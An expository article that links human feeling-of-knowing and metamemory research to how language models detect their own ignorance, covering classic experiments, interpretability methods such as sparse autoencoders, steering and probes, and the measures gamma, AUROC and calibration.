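# What human metamemory research suggests about how language models could know what they do not know

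## Metamemory, language models and the measures used for both

Metamemory is people's judgments about their own memory and how they use those judgments. Suppose someone is asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, when Michael Batkin is a name researchers made up. They will probably reply within a second that they have never heard of him, without running through every athlete they can think of. A large language model, a program that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time, may also reply that it does not know the name, or it may name a sport anyway. Fluent text that is false or unsupported is called hallucination, and declining to answer for lack of knowledge is called abstention. Psychologists have studied since the 1960s how people can tell so quickly that they do not know something. More recently, interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, have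 begun to find out how models come to reply that they do not know.

People can say at once that they don't know something even when the name in the question is familiar. *Our knowledge of our own knowledge* (Koriat, 1995) gives the example of the phone number of Woody Allen's parents, which people immediately say they don't know, although they know who Woody Allen is. People can also be sure that they know a name they cannot recall, or that they would recognize it. Psychologists call that judgment a feeling of knowing. Applied to a model, the phrase here means only a score for how answerable a question is, with no claim about experience. This narrow definition is useful because researchers use related terms loosely. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found no agreed definition of metacognition for language models, and many papers that use the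 word for any model that reviews and revises its own output.

### Hart's procedure and the two kinds of explanation

The experimental study of the feeling of knowing began with Hart (1965), *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*. Participants first tried to recall the answers to general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each question they missed, they judged whether they would recognize the right answer. They then took a multiple-choice test on the missed questions, with Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter as the options for the planet. If the judgments reflect what is in memory, people should choose correctly more often on the questions whose answers they expected to recognize. In both of Hart's experiments, one with 22 people and one with 16, the judgments were fairly accurate predictors of recognition.

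Psychologists have since run this recall-judgment-recognition procedure dozens of times, and people's judgments are usually more accurate than chance but well short of perfect. Some of the shortfall comes from the recognition test. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) point out in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* that a person who knows nothing about an item can still pick the right option by luck or by ruling out the others. Their correct judgment of "I don't know this one" is then scored as an error.

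Hart thought such judgments were useful because people often can't recall what they have stored in memory. An indicator of what is stored would save effort, since a person could stop searching for what is absent and keep trying for what is there. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, describe this process as two flows of information between an object-level, where remembering happens, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object-level. Monitoring is the flow from the object-level to the meta-level. Control is the flow back, which starts, continues or ends an activity such as a search.

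Monitoring and control can vary separately. Nelson and Narens mention a study on Mount Everest in which high altitude made people give fewer wrong answers, while they recalled as many right ones as before. Apparently the altitude had changed their threshold for saying an answer aloud, not their memory. Nelson and Narens also describe a mechanism that monitors without controlling anything, which they compare to a time traveller who can watch history but not affect it. A language model could likewise have an internal signal of ignorance that does not stop it from answering.

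The distinction does not explain where the judgment comes from. Hart hypothesized trace access, in which a monitor detects the stored answer directly, before the person retrieves it. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this to a computer's directory, which lists the files on a disk so that the computer can report a missing file without reading any file's contents. In one version, each answer has a memory strength, and there are two thresholds, R for recall and a lower one, F, for the feeling of knowing. If the strength is above R, the person recalls the answer. If it is between F and R, they cannot recall the answer but feel that they know it. If it is below F, they feel that they do not know it.

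The rival explanations are inferential. On this view, people cannot inspect the missing answer, so they judge from how familiar the question's terms are, how much they know about the topic, and what fragments come to mind when they try to recall it. Nelson and colleagues listed six plausible mechanisms of each kind. According to Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, two inferential accounts have since gained the most support. One is based on cue familiarity, which is how familiar the question's terms are, whether or not the person knows the answer. The other is based on accessibility, which is how much information comes to mind and how easily, whether or not it is correct.

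Trace-access theories, in which a monitor reads the memory store directly, easily explain why people's judgments are accurate but have trouble explaining the mistakes. Mistakes are unsurprising if people infer from cues, but a theory of this kind has to explain why the cues usually point the right way. Making the words of a question more familiar, without teaching anyone the answer, should raise judgments that rest on cue familiarity and have no effect on judgments that rest on trace access. Experiments of this sort have led most researchers away from trace access.

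Nelson and colleagues also objected to the threshold version because memory strength is hypothetical and nobody can measure it directly. Language models are easier to study in at least one respect, because a researcher can record every number the model computes on the way to its answer.

### What a language model does with a name

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, has 18 layers, and the larger Gemma 2 9B has 42. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and the running total at each token's position is called the residual stream.

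Attention heads and feed-forward networks both add to the vector at each position. Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at one token assigns a weight to each token up to that point and brings in information from the ones with the most weight. Feed-forward networks work on a single position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. It then selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

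Suppose a language model is asked when the player LeBron James was born. The name covers more than one token, and "James" alone could refer to many people. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that two Gemma 2 models handle such questions in much the same way as models studied earlier. Attention heads in early layers gather the name into its last token. Heads in later layers extract the relevant attributes from that token and move them to the end of the prompt, where the answer starts. The last token of a name is therefore a sensible place to look for a sign that the model recognizes the name, and the end of the prompt for a sign that it can answer the particular question.

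Language models are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text, so it would naturally follow "Wilson Brown was born in" with a place or a year, whether or not such a person exists. Chat fine-tuning then trains the base model to behave as an assistant, and abstention can be an explicit goal at this stage. Google's technical report on Gemma 2, which Ferrando and colleagues quote, mentions fine-tuning data that encourage refusals in order to reduce hallucination. Ferrando and colleagues call a refusal due to ignorance a knowledge refusal, to distinguish it from a refusal for safety reasons, such as declining to help with a crime.

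### Features, steering and probes

Researchers can record the residual stream, but its few thousand numbers mean little on their own. Much interpretability work relies on an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model encodes an interpretable property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, as a direction in the space of possible vectors, and each vector is approximately a sum of a few such directions. One of these directions is called a feature, and papers that use the method below also call it a latent.

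A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that learns a set of features from a model's recorded activations. Given a vector x, it first computes an activation for each of its features, of which there are many more than x has numbers, and sets to zero every activation that falls below a learned threshold. It then tries to rebuild x from the ones that remain:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, aⱼ is how active that feature is on this input, and b is a constant vector. Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction plus λ times the number of active features. Without the second term, the autoencoder could use all its features to represent every vector. A larger λ leads it to use fewer features but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

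The autoencoder learns features without labels, and researchers name each feature afterwards by inspecting the text on which it is active. They might label a feature "unknown name" if it is active on invented names and inactive on famous ones. The label is an interpretation, and other tests have to support it.

Steering is the most direct of these tests. The researcher adds a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model runs and watches what happens to the output:

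x_new = x + αd

The number α sets the size of the added vector. Ferrando and colleagues asked a Gemma 2 chat model about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, and it declined to answer. When they added the direction of a "known name" feature, it made up an answer. These experiments used values of α between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector, and adding a vector that large might disrupt the model whatever its direction. The researchers therefore repeated the steering with ten randomly chosen features and compared the refusal rates.

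To train a probe, a researcher collects the model's activations for many questions, labels each question by whether the model answered it correctly, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the rest of the model uses it. In Nelson and Narens's terms, a probe is evidence about what a model could monitor, and provides little evidence about control. Steering, which changes the activations, tests control more directly, although an effect from a very large change does not establish that the same feature governs the model's ordinary behaviour.

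Timing also matters when comparing a model's signal with a human judgment. Nelson and Narens distinguish confidence in an answer already given from a feeling of knowing, which is a prediction. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) compares several model signals, some available before the model answers and some only afterward. A probe on the model's internal vectors needs no answer, and neither does the probability the model gives to the token "Yes" when asked whether it knows. Other measures need twenty sampled answers, or one finished answer for the model to assess. Only the measures available before any answer resemble the judgment in Hart's second step.

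### Ranking and calibration

Whether the judge is a person or a model, a researcher ends up with a list of questions, a score for each, and a record of which ones turned out right. Psychologists usually summarize the list with Goodman and Kruskal's gamma. Take every pair made of one right item and one wrong item. The pair is concordant if the right item has the higher score and discordant if the wrong one does. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

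gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

which runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for no relationship. Here are five questions with scores out of 100:

| Question | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | right |
| 2 | 70 | wrong |
| 3 | 60 | right |
| 4 | 40 | right |
| 5 | 20 | wrong |

Three right items and two wrong ones make six pairs of one right and one wrong item. Question 1 scores higher than both wrong items. Questions 3 and 4 score higher than question 5 but lower than question 2. So C = 4, D = 2, and gamma = 2/6, or about 0.33.

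Machine-learning researchers more often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of right items that score above it against the share of wrong items that do. The area has a simpler reading, which Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, set out: it is the chance that a right item, drawn at random, outscores a wrong item drawn at random. Guessing gives 0.5. In the example a right item wins four pairs out of six, so AUROC is 0.67. When there are no ties, AUROC is just C / (C + D), and a line of algebra gives

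AUROC = (gamma + 1) / 2

The example agrees: (0.33 + 1) / 2 = 0.67.

Ties distort the conversion from gamma to AUROC because gamma discards tied pairs, whereas AUROC counts each as half a win. Higham and Higham work through an imaginary learner who rates 50 word pairs and later recalls 30 of them. With the ratings sorted into ten bins, gamma is 0.904, which converts to 0.95, close to the true AUROC of 0.94. With the same ratings in only two bins, gamma rises to 0.932 and converts to 0.97, but the AUROC calculated from the same counts falls to 0.84. Many feeling-of-knowing studies have collected yes-or-no judgments, which are equivalent to two bins, so converting their gammas will overstate how accurate the participants' judgments were.

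Studies of language models run into the same difficulty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) asks models only for a yes or no on whether they know an answer. AUROC needs finer-grained confidence to be informative, so the paper uses d′, a measure from signal detection theory that compares how often the model replies "yes" on questions it gets right with how often it does so on questions it gets wrong. Gamma also cannot always be computed. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell which items they had produced themselves, but it could not compute gamma for most models on those items because, with almost no errors, there were no right-wrong pairs to count.

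Gamma and AUROC both measure how well scores rank right answers above wrong ones, which psychologists call resolution. They don't measure calibration. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it rates at 70% are right. Dividing every score in the table by ten leaves the ranking unchanged and gamma at 0.33, but it lowers the average stated probability from 56% to 5.6%, although 60% of the answers are right. Nelson and Narens note that people can have the opposite fault, ranking their answers perfectly while being overconfident about all of them. Liu and colleagues report mixed calibration results for models, with overconfidence on most tasks and underconfidence on at least one.

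Abstention depends on both properties. Suppose the judge in the table answers whenever the score is above 50. It answers question 2 and gets it wrong, a false commitment, and it withholds its answer to question 4, which it would have got right, a false abstention. With a threshold of 30, it answers question 4 correctly but still gets question 2 wrong. With a threshold of 80, it avoids the error on question 2 but also withholds correct answers to questions 3 and 4. No threshold avoids both kinds of mistake, because the ranking puts a wrong item above two right ones. Better calibration would not change that, but it would help in choosing the threshold in advance, because answers given 50% confidence would be right about half the time.

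This conversion puts human and model results on roughly the same scale. In one of Nelson and colleagues' experiments, 32 students ranked 21 questions they had missed. They saw three questions at a time and chose the one whose answer they were most likely to recognize. The mean gamma for predicting recognition was 0.29, or an AUROC of about 0.65. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.60 for a trained score in a version of the open model Qwen2.5, judging 440 mathematics problems from the question alone, and 0.91 once the model's full written reasoning was available.

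The gap between the students' 0.65 and the model's 0.60 means little because the two figures cover different kinds of items. The students' figure covers only questions they had failed to answer. Koriat objects that Hart's procedure drops every correct recall merely because the experimenter knows it is correct, when the aim is to find out whether the person knows. The model's figure covers both solved and unsolved problems, and a mixture of easy and hopeless items is generally easier to rank than a set of near misses. Lucky guesses on the multiple-choice test lower the students' figure further. Comparisons within one procedure, such as the model's rise from 0.60 to 0.91, are much more reliable.

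## How people reject unfamiliar questions quickly

Glucksberg and McCloskey (1981), in *Decisions About Ignorance*, found that people say "I don't know" faster when they have learned nothing relevant to a question than when they have learned that the answer is unknown. Participants first memorized which statements about various people were true, which were false, and which had an unknown truth value. For example, they might learn that nobody knows whether John owns a chair. They then answered questions with "true", "false" or "don't know".

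Glucksberg and McCloskey proposed that people first search memory for anything relevant to the question. If they find nothing, they can immediately answer "don't know". If they find something, they have to work out whether it answers the question, which takes time even when it is only a reminder that they don't know the fact. People also tend to be less confident in these slower "don't know" answers.

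*Knowing That You Don't Know* (Klin, Guzmán and Levine, 1997) extended the work to stories. In six experiments, readers answered questions about things a narrative had described as unknown and about things it had not mentioned. They answered questions about unmentioned things faster, but only in certain conditions, and the speed of these answers depended on how familiar the question was. Koriat and Levy-Sadot point out that, in these experiments and in Glucksberg and McCloskey's, making a question more familiar slowed people's "don't know" replies and made them more likely to claim, wrongly, that they knew the answer. The delay could come from having more facts to check, but the false claims suggest that people also take familiarity as a sign of knowledge.

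### A fast check with two criteria

Research on word recognition has produced a more exact account of how a fast rejection could work. Atkinson and Juola (1974), in *Search and Decision Processes in Recognition Memory*, had people memorize a long list of words and then decide, for one test word at a time, whether it was on the list. In their model, each test word immediately produces a familiarity value, and the person compares it with a low criterion and a high one:

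1. If the value is below the low criterion, the person answers "no" without searching.
2. If it is above the high criterion, the person answers "yes" without searching.
3. If it is in between, the person searches the memorized list and answers according to what the search finds.

Some new words happen to feel familiar and some old ones don't, so the fast answers are sometimes wrong. Suppose familiarity follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a mean of 0 for new words and 2 for old ones. Suppose also that a person rejects any word below the low criterion of 0.5 without a search. If Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, the person would correctly reject Φ(0.5), or about 69%, of new words this way, but would also wrongly reject Φ(0.5 − 2) = Φ(−1.5), or about 7%, of old ones.

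Now suppose the person has recently come across some of the new words elsewhere, which raises their average familiarity from 0 to 0.5. The model then gives these figures:

| Type of word | Mean familiarity | Fast "no" | Search | Fast "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0 | 69% | 24% | 7% |
| New, but seen elsewhere | 0.5 | 50% | 34% | 16% |
| Old | 2 | 7% | 24% | 69% |

The share of new words that people quickly accept by mistake rises from 7% to 16%. Correct rejections also slow down, because more of them need a search. If a fast answer takes 0.6 seconds, an answer after a search takes 1 second, and searches never go wrong, the average time for a correct "no" rises from 0.70 to 0.76 seconds. Familiarity had the same two effects on "don't know" replies. Atkinson and Juola saw both effects in word recognition too. When a word that was not on the list came up a second time in the test, people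 rejected it more slowly and made more errors.

A person can move the low criterion without changing the familiarity values, so setting it is a form of control in Nelson and Narens's sense. Lowering it to 0 would cut the share of old words wrongly rejected from 7% to 2%, but the person would then reject only 50% of new words without a search. They might keep the higher criterion if they are in a hurry, or lower it if they mind missing an old word.

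The model needs adjustment before it can describe how people answer questions. In word recognition, a word's familiarity is direct evidence, because the task is to say whether one has seen the word before. Familiarity with a question's terms is weaker evidence that one knows the answer. Someone can hear of Woody Allen hundreds of times without learning his parents' phone number. Not recognizing a name is therefore a good reason to give up, but recognizing it is only a reason to search further. This is a reason to give an abstaining system two checks rather than one. In Koriat and Levy-Sadot's own model, familiarity raises the feeling of knowing early on and also allows a search, whose results can then affect that feeling.

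### Judging before retrieving

Hart collected feelings of knowing only after people had failed to recall an answer. Reder (1987), in *Strategy Selection in Question Answering*, looked for a judgment that comes before any attempt at recall. Her task was like a game show in which contestants buzz in when they think they can answer, without having the answer ready. People responded to general-knowledge questions as fast as they could, either by answering or by indicating only whether they were likely to know the answer. Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009) report that people made the yes-or-no judgment considerably faster than they could begin saying the answer.

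Reder suggested that people use this early judgment to decide whether searching memory is worthwhile. In most earlier theories, people tried retrieval first and turned to calculation or reasoning if it failed, or started both at once and used whichever finished first. If people do judge first, the judgment should be part of ordinary answering, not an extra task added by the experimenter. *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) reports timings that fit this. People who simply answered took as long as the combined time that others took to report their choice of strategy and then answer.

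But we can't tell from speed alone where the judgment comes from. A person might retrieve the answer, or part of it, in half a second and need longer to put it into words. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, addressed this with arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27. Few people know the answers by heart, but they can learn them through repetition. Participants had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and computing it. If they chose to retrieve, they had 1.4 seconds to begin their answer, and if they chose to compute, they had 20 seconds. Correct retrievals within the deadline earned far more than correct calculations, so people had a reason to choose retrieval when they thought they knew the answer.

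People could usually retrieve the answer when they chose to, and usually could not have done so when they chose to compute. To find out what drove these choices, Reder and Ritter separately varied how often people saw whole problems and how often they saw the parts. The feeling of knowing followed exposure to the parts more closely than it did knowledge of the answer. For example, someone who had practised 25 + 39 became more inclined to claim to remember the answer to 25 × 39, a problem they had never seen. People were just as likely to choose retrieval for problems with a switched operator as for the originals.

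A monitor with direct access to the correct answer could not have produced those claims, because memory held no correct answer to detect. Retrieval could still explain them in another way. People may have mistaken 25 × 39 for 25 + 39, begun to retrieve 64, and based their judgment on that wrong answer.

Schunn and colleagues designed an experiment to rule this out. They analysed the choices of 20 students, who each completed about 250 trials with the same 850-millisecond deadline. Half the problems were multiplications, and the other half used an invented operation, written #, whose results nobody could have known beforehand. For 52 # 34, for example, students added 5 and 3, added 2 and 4, multiplied the two sums and then multiplied by 3 to get 144. They reported the last two digits, 44.

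A quarter of the trials used problems that students rarely got to answer. On five of every seven presentations of these problems, the screen went blank as soon as students chose between retrieving and computing. They neither worked out the answer nor saw it, so they became more familiar with the problem but learned almost nothing about its answer. These blank trials still made students more likely to choose retrieval, which should not happen if their choices depend on partly recalling an answer. For the same total time spent looking at a problem, students chose retrieval about equally often whether or not they had usually been able to answer it, although they knew the answers to only 9.6% of the rarely answered problems, compared with 25.9% of the ordinary ones.

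Schunn and colleagues found no sign that more blank trials led to faster answers, as would be expected if the trials had helped students learn the answers in some hidden way. In a second experiment, familiarity with the problems still influenced students' choices 24 hours later.

Across all the problems, choices were very accurate, with a mean gamma of 0.82 for multiplication and 0.87 for the invented operation. Two-way choices raise gamma, but students were clearly discriminating well. Familiarity helped them because they also learned something about an ordinary problem's answer each time they saw it, but it misled them when the experiment broke that connection. This partly explains how people can judge correctly most of the time without using the answer, since outside the laboratory, people who have often met a topic have usually learned some facts about it.

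### Why a familiarity check saves effort

Schunn and colleagues also raise a difficulty for their own account. Judging whether one knows an answer before trying to retrieve it is pointless if the judgment takes as much work as the retrieval. Their computer model, SAC (source of activation confusion), avoids this problem by representing memory as a network. The numbers and the operator are linked to a node for the whole problem, which is linked to the answer. Activation starting from the numbers therefore reaches the problem node before the answer. The model uses the problem node's activation to choose between retrieving and computing, so it can choose before the answer is retrieved.

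Each node has a long-term strength, B, that depends on its history:

B = c(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

Here tᵢ is the time since the i-th exposure, and c and d are positive constants. Every exposure adds something, and its contribution fades quickly at first and then slowly. With d = 0.5, an exposure would count half as much after four hours as after one hour, and a quarter as much after sixteen.

Seeing a problem also briefly raises its node's activation above its long-term strength, B. In the simulations, 80% of the excess disappears after each trial. A node with a long-term strength of 20 and a current activation of 60 would drop to 28 after one trial and to about 20.3 after three. Any effect of familiarity a day later must therefore come from the long-term strength.

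The model can also make the mistake that people made with switched operators. If it has practised 25 + 39 and is then given 25 × 39, the two shared numbers activate the strong node for the practised problem. The resulting strong activation favours retrieval, even though the model has never learned the product.

### Familiar cues and answers people cannot recall

In the arithmetic experiments, people made their choices in under a second. Familiarity also affects slower judgments, including those people make after failing to recall an answer. Researchers usually test this by priming, which means showing participants part of a question beforehand in an unrelated task. Reder asked people to judge how common certain words were, and some of those words later appeared in general-knowledge questions. According to Koriat and Levy-Sadot, this made people more likely to think at first that they knew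 the answers, but it did not help them recall or recognize more of them.

Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992) compared priming the cue with priming the missing answer. If people had access to the stored answer, a recent encounter with it should make them more confident that they would recognize it. Priming the answer generally had no effect, while priming the cue raised their feeling of knowing. However, Schunn and colleagues note that in some of the experiments, priming the answer did raise judgments, and that priming the cue sometimes made recall less accurate.

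Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim (1993) studied the same question using interference. Their participants learned two lists of word pairs. If the first list pairs "river" with "candle" and the second pairs "river" with "ladder", the first pair tends to interfere with recall of the second, which psychologists call proactive interference. Seeing "river" twice should make people more confident about the second pair if they judge by the cue, but if anything less confident if they judge by their chances of retrieving "ladder". When participants failed to recall a second-list word, their feeling of knowing it was higher if the cue had appeared in both lists. Repeating the response words had no such effect.

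These experiments are stronger evidence against trace access than for cue familiarity over accessibility, because priming a cue may also bring more information to mind. In one of Metcalfe and colleagues' experiments, priming led people to produce more answers, both correct and incorrect. Koriat and Levy-Sadot cite Brown and Bradley (1985), in which people became more confident that they would recognize a US state's capital after seeing other cities in that state. The state may have become more familiar, or the cities may have come to mind as candidate answers. Schunn and colleagues' blank trials separate the two explanations better, because students saw nothing that could serve as a candidate answer, but those trials tested only rapid choices.

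People make a similar distinction in everyday language. *Ecological validity of don't remember and don't know* (2023) reports that younger and older adults, when asked about news events, rated the items they said they "didn't remember" as more familiar than those they said they "didn't know". This fits the idea that people say "I don't know" when the question itself is unfamiliar, although these ratings cannot show that low familiarity caused the reply.

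### "I would know it if it were true"

Familiarity cannot explain every confident rejection. Richard Nixon's name was familiar to any American adult in 1981, but most would have been certain that they had never shaken hands with him. In *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, Gentner and Collins (1981) asked one man whether he had, and he was quite sure he had not. When they asked how he knew, he said it was not something one would forget.

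Gentner and Collins call this a lack-of-knowledge inference. The person reasons that they would remember the claim if it were true, finds no such memory, and concludes that the claim is false. This conclusion goes further than "I don't know" because it is about the world. To draw it, the person also needs some idea of how complete their memory is.

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on that idea. Let p be the probability that the claim is true before any search of memory, and r the probability that the person would remember it if it were. Assuming that people never remember things that did not happen,

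P(true, given no memory) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

If p is 0.5 and r is 0.95, as it might be for meeting a president, finding no memory of the meeting lowers the probability that it happened from 50% to about 5%. If r is 0.2, as it might be for meeting a minor official, the probability falls only to about 44%.

Gentner and Collins expected r to be higher for important facts and for people who know the topic well. In their first experiment, 14 students read short scenarios and rated how likely various things were, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). One scenario was about a niece who remembered seeing an oriole and a starling. Students rated the chance that she had ever seen a robin (a memorable bird) or a wren (a less memorable one). Some versions added that she did not remember seeing the bird and described her either as knowledgeable about birds or as a five-year-old who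 knew little about them.

Adding that the person had no memory of the event lowered the average rating from 1.26 to −0.78. The rating fell much more for memorable things, from 2.39 to −0.97, than for forgettable ones, from 0.12 to −0.59. It also depended on expertise, averaging −1.46 when an expert could not remember something and a near-neutral −0.10 when a novice could not.

It is harder to explain how people estimate their own expertise while searching. Gentner and Collins tested a simple possibility, called intrinsic observation, in which people notice how many related facts come to mind and, if there are many, assume that the missing fact would have come to mind too. In a second experiment with 14 students, the person in each scenario remembered either two similar items or five. A missing memory lowered the average rating by 1.32 points when the person remembered two items and by only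 0.63 when the person remembered five, whereas intrinsic observation predicts a larger drop with five.

Gentner and Collins offer several possible reasons for the result. Students may have thought that recalling five items makes a sixth harder to recall. They may also have taken a long list mainly as a sign that the person had seen many things of that kind, and paid less attention to what the person would remember. The second experiment never described anyone as an expert or a novice, so the number of items may have conveyed expertise only weakly. The result counts against intrinsic observation but does not establish another explanation of how people judge what they ought to know.

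Both experiments also asked students to reason about somebody else's memory, at their own pace. They show that people accept the inference as a rule, but not that it explains rejections made within a second. The man asked about Nixon was sure of his answer before he gave any reasons, and may have made them up afterwards.

Recognition experiments that Gentner and Collins describe provide better evidence that people apply the rule to their own memory. Brown, Lewis and Monk (1977) found that people were more confident in rejecting a word that had not been on a list if they considered the word memorable. A person's own surname is an extreme case. It is so familiar that a simple familiarity check would tend to accept it, but the person can be sure it was not on the list because they would have noticed it. Brewer and Treyens (1981) similarly found that people asked about objects in a room were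 most confident in rejecting those that would have stood out.

Similar reasoning probably explains why people know at once that they don't know the phone number of Woody Allen's parents. They would remember having had a reason to learn it, and since they don't, they infer that they never learned the number, not that it doesn't exist. This reasoning can go badly wrong when people overestimate how much they know, because they will treat gaps in their memory as evidence that things are false. Gentner and Collins cite evidence that people are systematically overconfident about their general knowledge.

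### Brain evidence on judging ignorance

In *Two Dissociable Aspects of Feeling-of-Knowing*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2007) argue that judging that one knows something and judging that one doesn't depend on different brain regions. They link knowing that one does not know to the right ventral prefrontal cortex and the insula, and a positive feeling of knowing to prefrontal regions more generally. This suggests that the two judgments are not simply high and low readings on one scale, since both should then depend on the same regions. However, these associations are weak evidence about mechanism, because a region can be active during a judgment without being necessary for it.

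In *Reversible Silencing of the Frontopolar Cortex Selectively Impairs Metacognitive Judgment on Non-experience in Primates*, Miyamoto, Setsuie and colleagues (2018) tested whether macaques need the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, to judge their own memory. The monkeys saw a series of pictures and then judged whether a test picture had been among them. After each judgment they placed a high or a low bet on being right, so a monkey with good metamemory would bet high more often when its judgment was correct. When the researchers temporarily silenced the frontopolar cortex, the monkeys' bets became less accurate for pictures they had not seen. They still recognized pictures as well as before, and their bets on pictures they had seen were just as accurate.

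This is good evidence that macaques need a particular brain region to evaluate their judgments that something is new, but not their judgments that something is old. It is less direct evidence about human "don't know" replies. The monkeys bet after deciding, so the bets measured confidence in an answer they had already given, not a prediction about a future one. An unanswerable question also often isn't new in the way a picture can be, because every word in it may be familiar.

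## How partial recall produces a feeling of knowing

Familiarity can lead someone to search memory, and the search often turns up related information but not the answer. A person trying to name the tiny principality between France and Spain might think of mountains, a first letter, or the name of some other small country. According to Koriat's accessibility model, people use these by-products of the search to judge whether they know the answer. They feel that they know it when a lot comes to mind easily, and that they don't when nothing comes to mind.

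The model also assumes that people cannot directly tell right fragments from wrong ones. Someone who thinks that the principality starts with A (it is Andorra) should have about as strong a feeling of knowing as someone who thinks that it starts with L, because each has one letter. Blake (1973) seemed to support an older idea, that people respond only to fragments of the correct answer. His participants memorized three-letter strings, and when they could not recall a whole string, they expected to recognize it 32% of the time if they had no letters right and 73% of the time if they had two right. But Blake made everyone give three letters and counted only the correct ones. Koriat objects that this makes the explanation circular, because people who respond only to correct letters must already be able to tell which letters are correct, and that ability is what needs explaining.

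### Right and wrong letters

Koriat therefore let people leave letters out. Thirty students each saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second per string. After each string, they named ink colours for about 18 seconds, then reported as many letters as they could. They earned a point for each correct letter, but any wrong letter reduced their score for that string to zero, so they had a reason to omit letters they doubted. They then rated their chance of picking out the string from eight options, and tried to do so.

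| Letters reported | Mean judgment | Recognized |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 12% |
| 1 | 21% | 53% |
| 2 | 40% | 51% |
| 3 | 64% | 70% |
| 4 | 88% | 90% |

When Koriat compared reports with the same number of right letters, the judgment was higher for the report with more wrong letters in 19 of 20 comparisons, though recognition was usually lower. In the most extreme cases, two students repeated the string from the previous trial, getting all four letters wrong, and gave an average judgment of 90%. Across all reports, the average judgment fell from 68% when students reported no wrong letters to 39% when they reported three, because students who reported more wrong letters also reported fewer right ones.

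Students still gave higher judgments when the letters they reported were right. When they reported four letters, their judgments averaged 89% if all four were right and 82% if some were wrong. Students may have known directly which letters were right, but ease of recall could also explain the difference. In a second experiment, 24 students memorized five-letter strings, and Koriat timed how long they took to begin reporting. For a given number of letters, students generally began accurate reports sooner than inaccurate ones. They also gave higher judgments after a quick start (43% on average) than after a slow one (39%). People can therefore use speed as a clue to accuracy without inspecting the stored string.

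A judgment based on the number of letters recalled works because most of the letters people report are correct, about 89% in both experiments. The number of letters a student reported for a string correlated 0.83 with the number of correct letters and 0.00 with the number of wrong ones, so counting all the letters was nearly as good as counting only the correct ones.

Students' judgments predicted recognition no better than a simple count of the letters they reported. The judgments should have done better if students had some further access to their memories. Koriat divided the counts and the judgments into high and low, and found a mean gamma with recognition of 0.58 for the counts and 0.55 for the judgments. The 0.58 comes from only 27 students, because the other three never reported fewer than three letters. For the same 27 students, the gamma for the judgments was 0.51. The result was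 similar across the full range of values, where the average correlations with recognition were 0.33 for the counts and 0.34 for the judgments.

These results have two weaknesses as evidence about everyday memory. A string of random consonants gives people almost nothing to base a judgment on except letters. Students also gave their judgments right after reporting the letters, and may have felt that reporting more letters called for a higher judgment.

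A third experiment used meanings instead of letters. Twenty-four students learned Hebrew translations for 48 made-up "Somali" words. When they could not recall a translation, they could say whether it meant something good or bad, or abstain. Their feeling of knowing averaged 50% when they answered correctly, 47% when they answered incorrectly and 35% when they abstained. But students recognized 61% of the words they had given higher judgments and 57% of the words they had given lower ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment supports the model's account of where judgments come from, but it could not test why they are usually accurate.

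### When the wrong answer comes to mind

In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (1995) asked 36 students 95 general-knowledge questions. After trying to answer, the students rated their chance of recognizing each answer among four options, then took the recognition test. Koriat measured a question's accessibility as the percentage of students who gave any answer, right or wrong, and its output-bound accuracy as the percentage of those answers that were right.

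A question can be very hard and still have high output-bound accuracy, which is the share of given answers that are correct. Only six students answered when asked for Bob Dylan's original family name, but all six correctly said Zimmerman, so output-bound accuracy was 100%. Fourteen answered when asked for the first Roman emperor, but none said Augustus, so it was zero. A question is called deceptive when it brings more wrong answers than right ones to mind. A well-known example is asking for the capital of Australia, which many people think is Sydney.

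Suppose two questions each bring four fragments to mind, with an output-bound accuracy of 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second. A person who goes by the number of fragments will be equally confident about both questions, although on average 3.2 of the fragments will be right for the first and only 0.8 for the second.

The same arithmetic shows why judgments can become worse than useless. Let n be the number of fragments and a the output-bound accuracy, and suppose that recognition depends on how far right fragments outnumber wrong ones. On average, the difference is

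na − n(1 − a) = n(2a − 1)

| Output-bound accuracy | Fragments | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | +2.4 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
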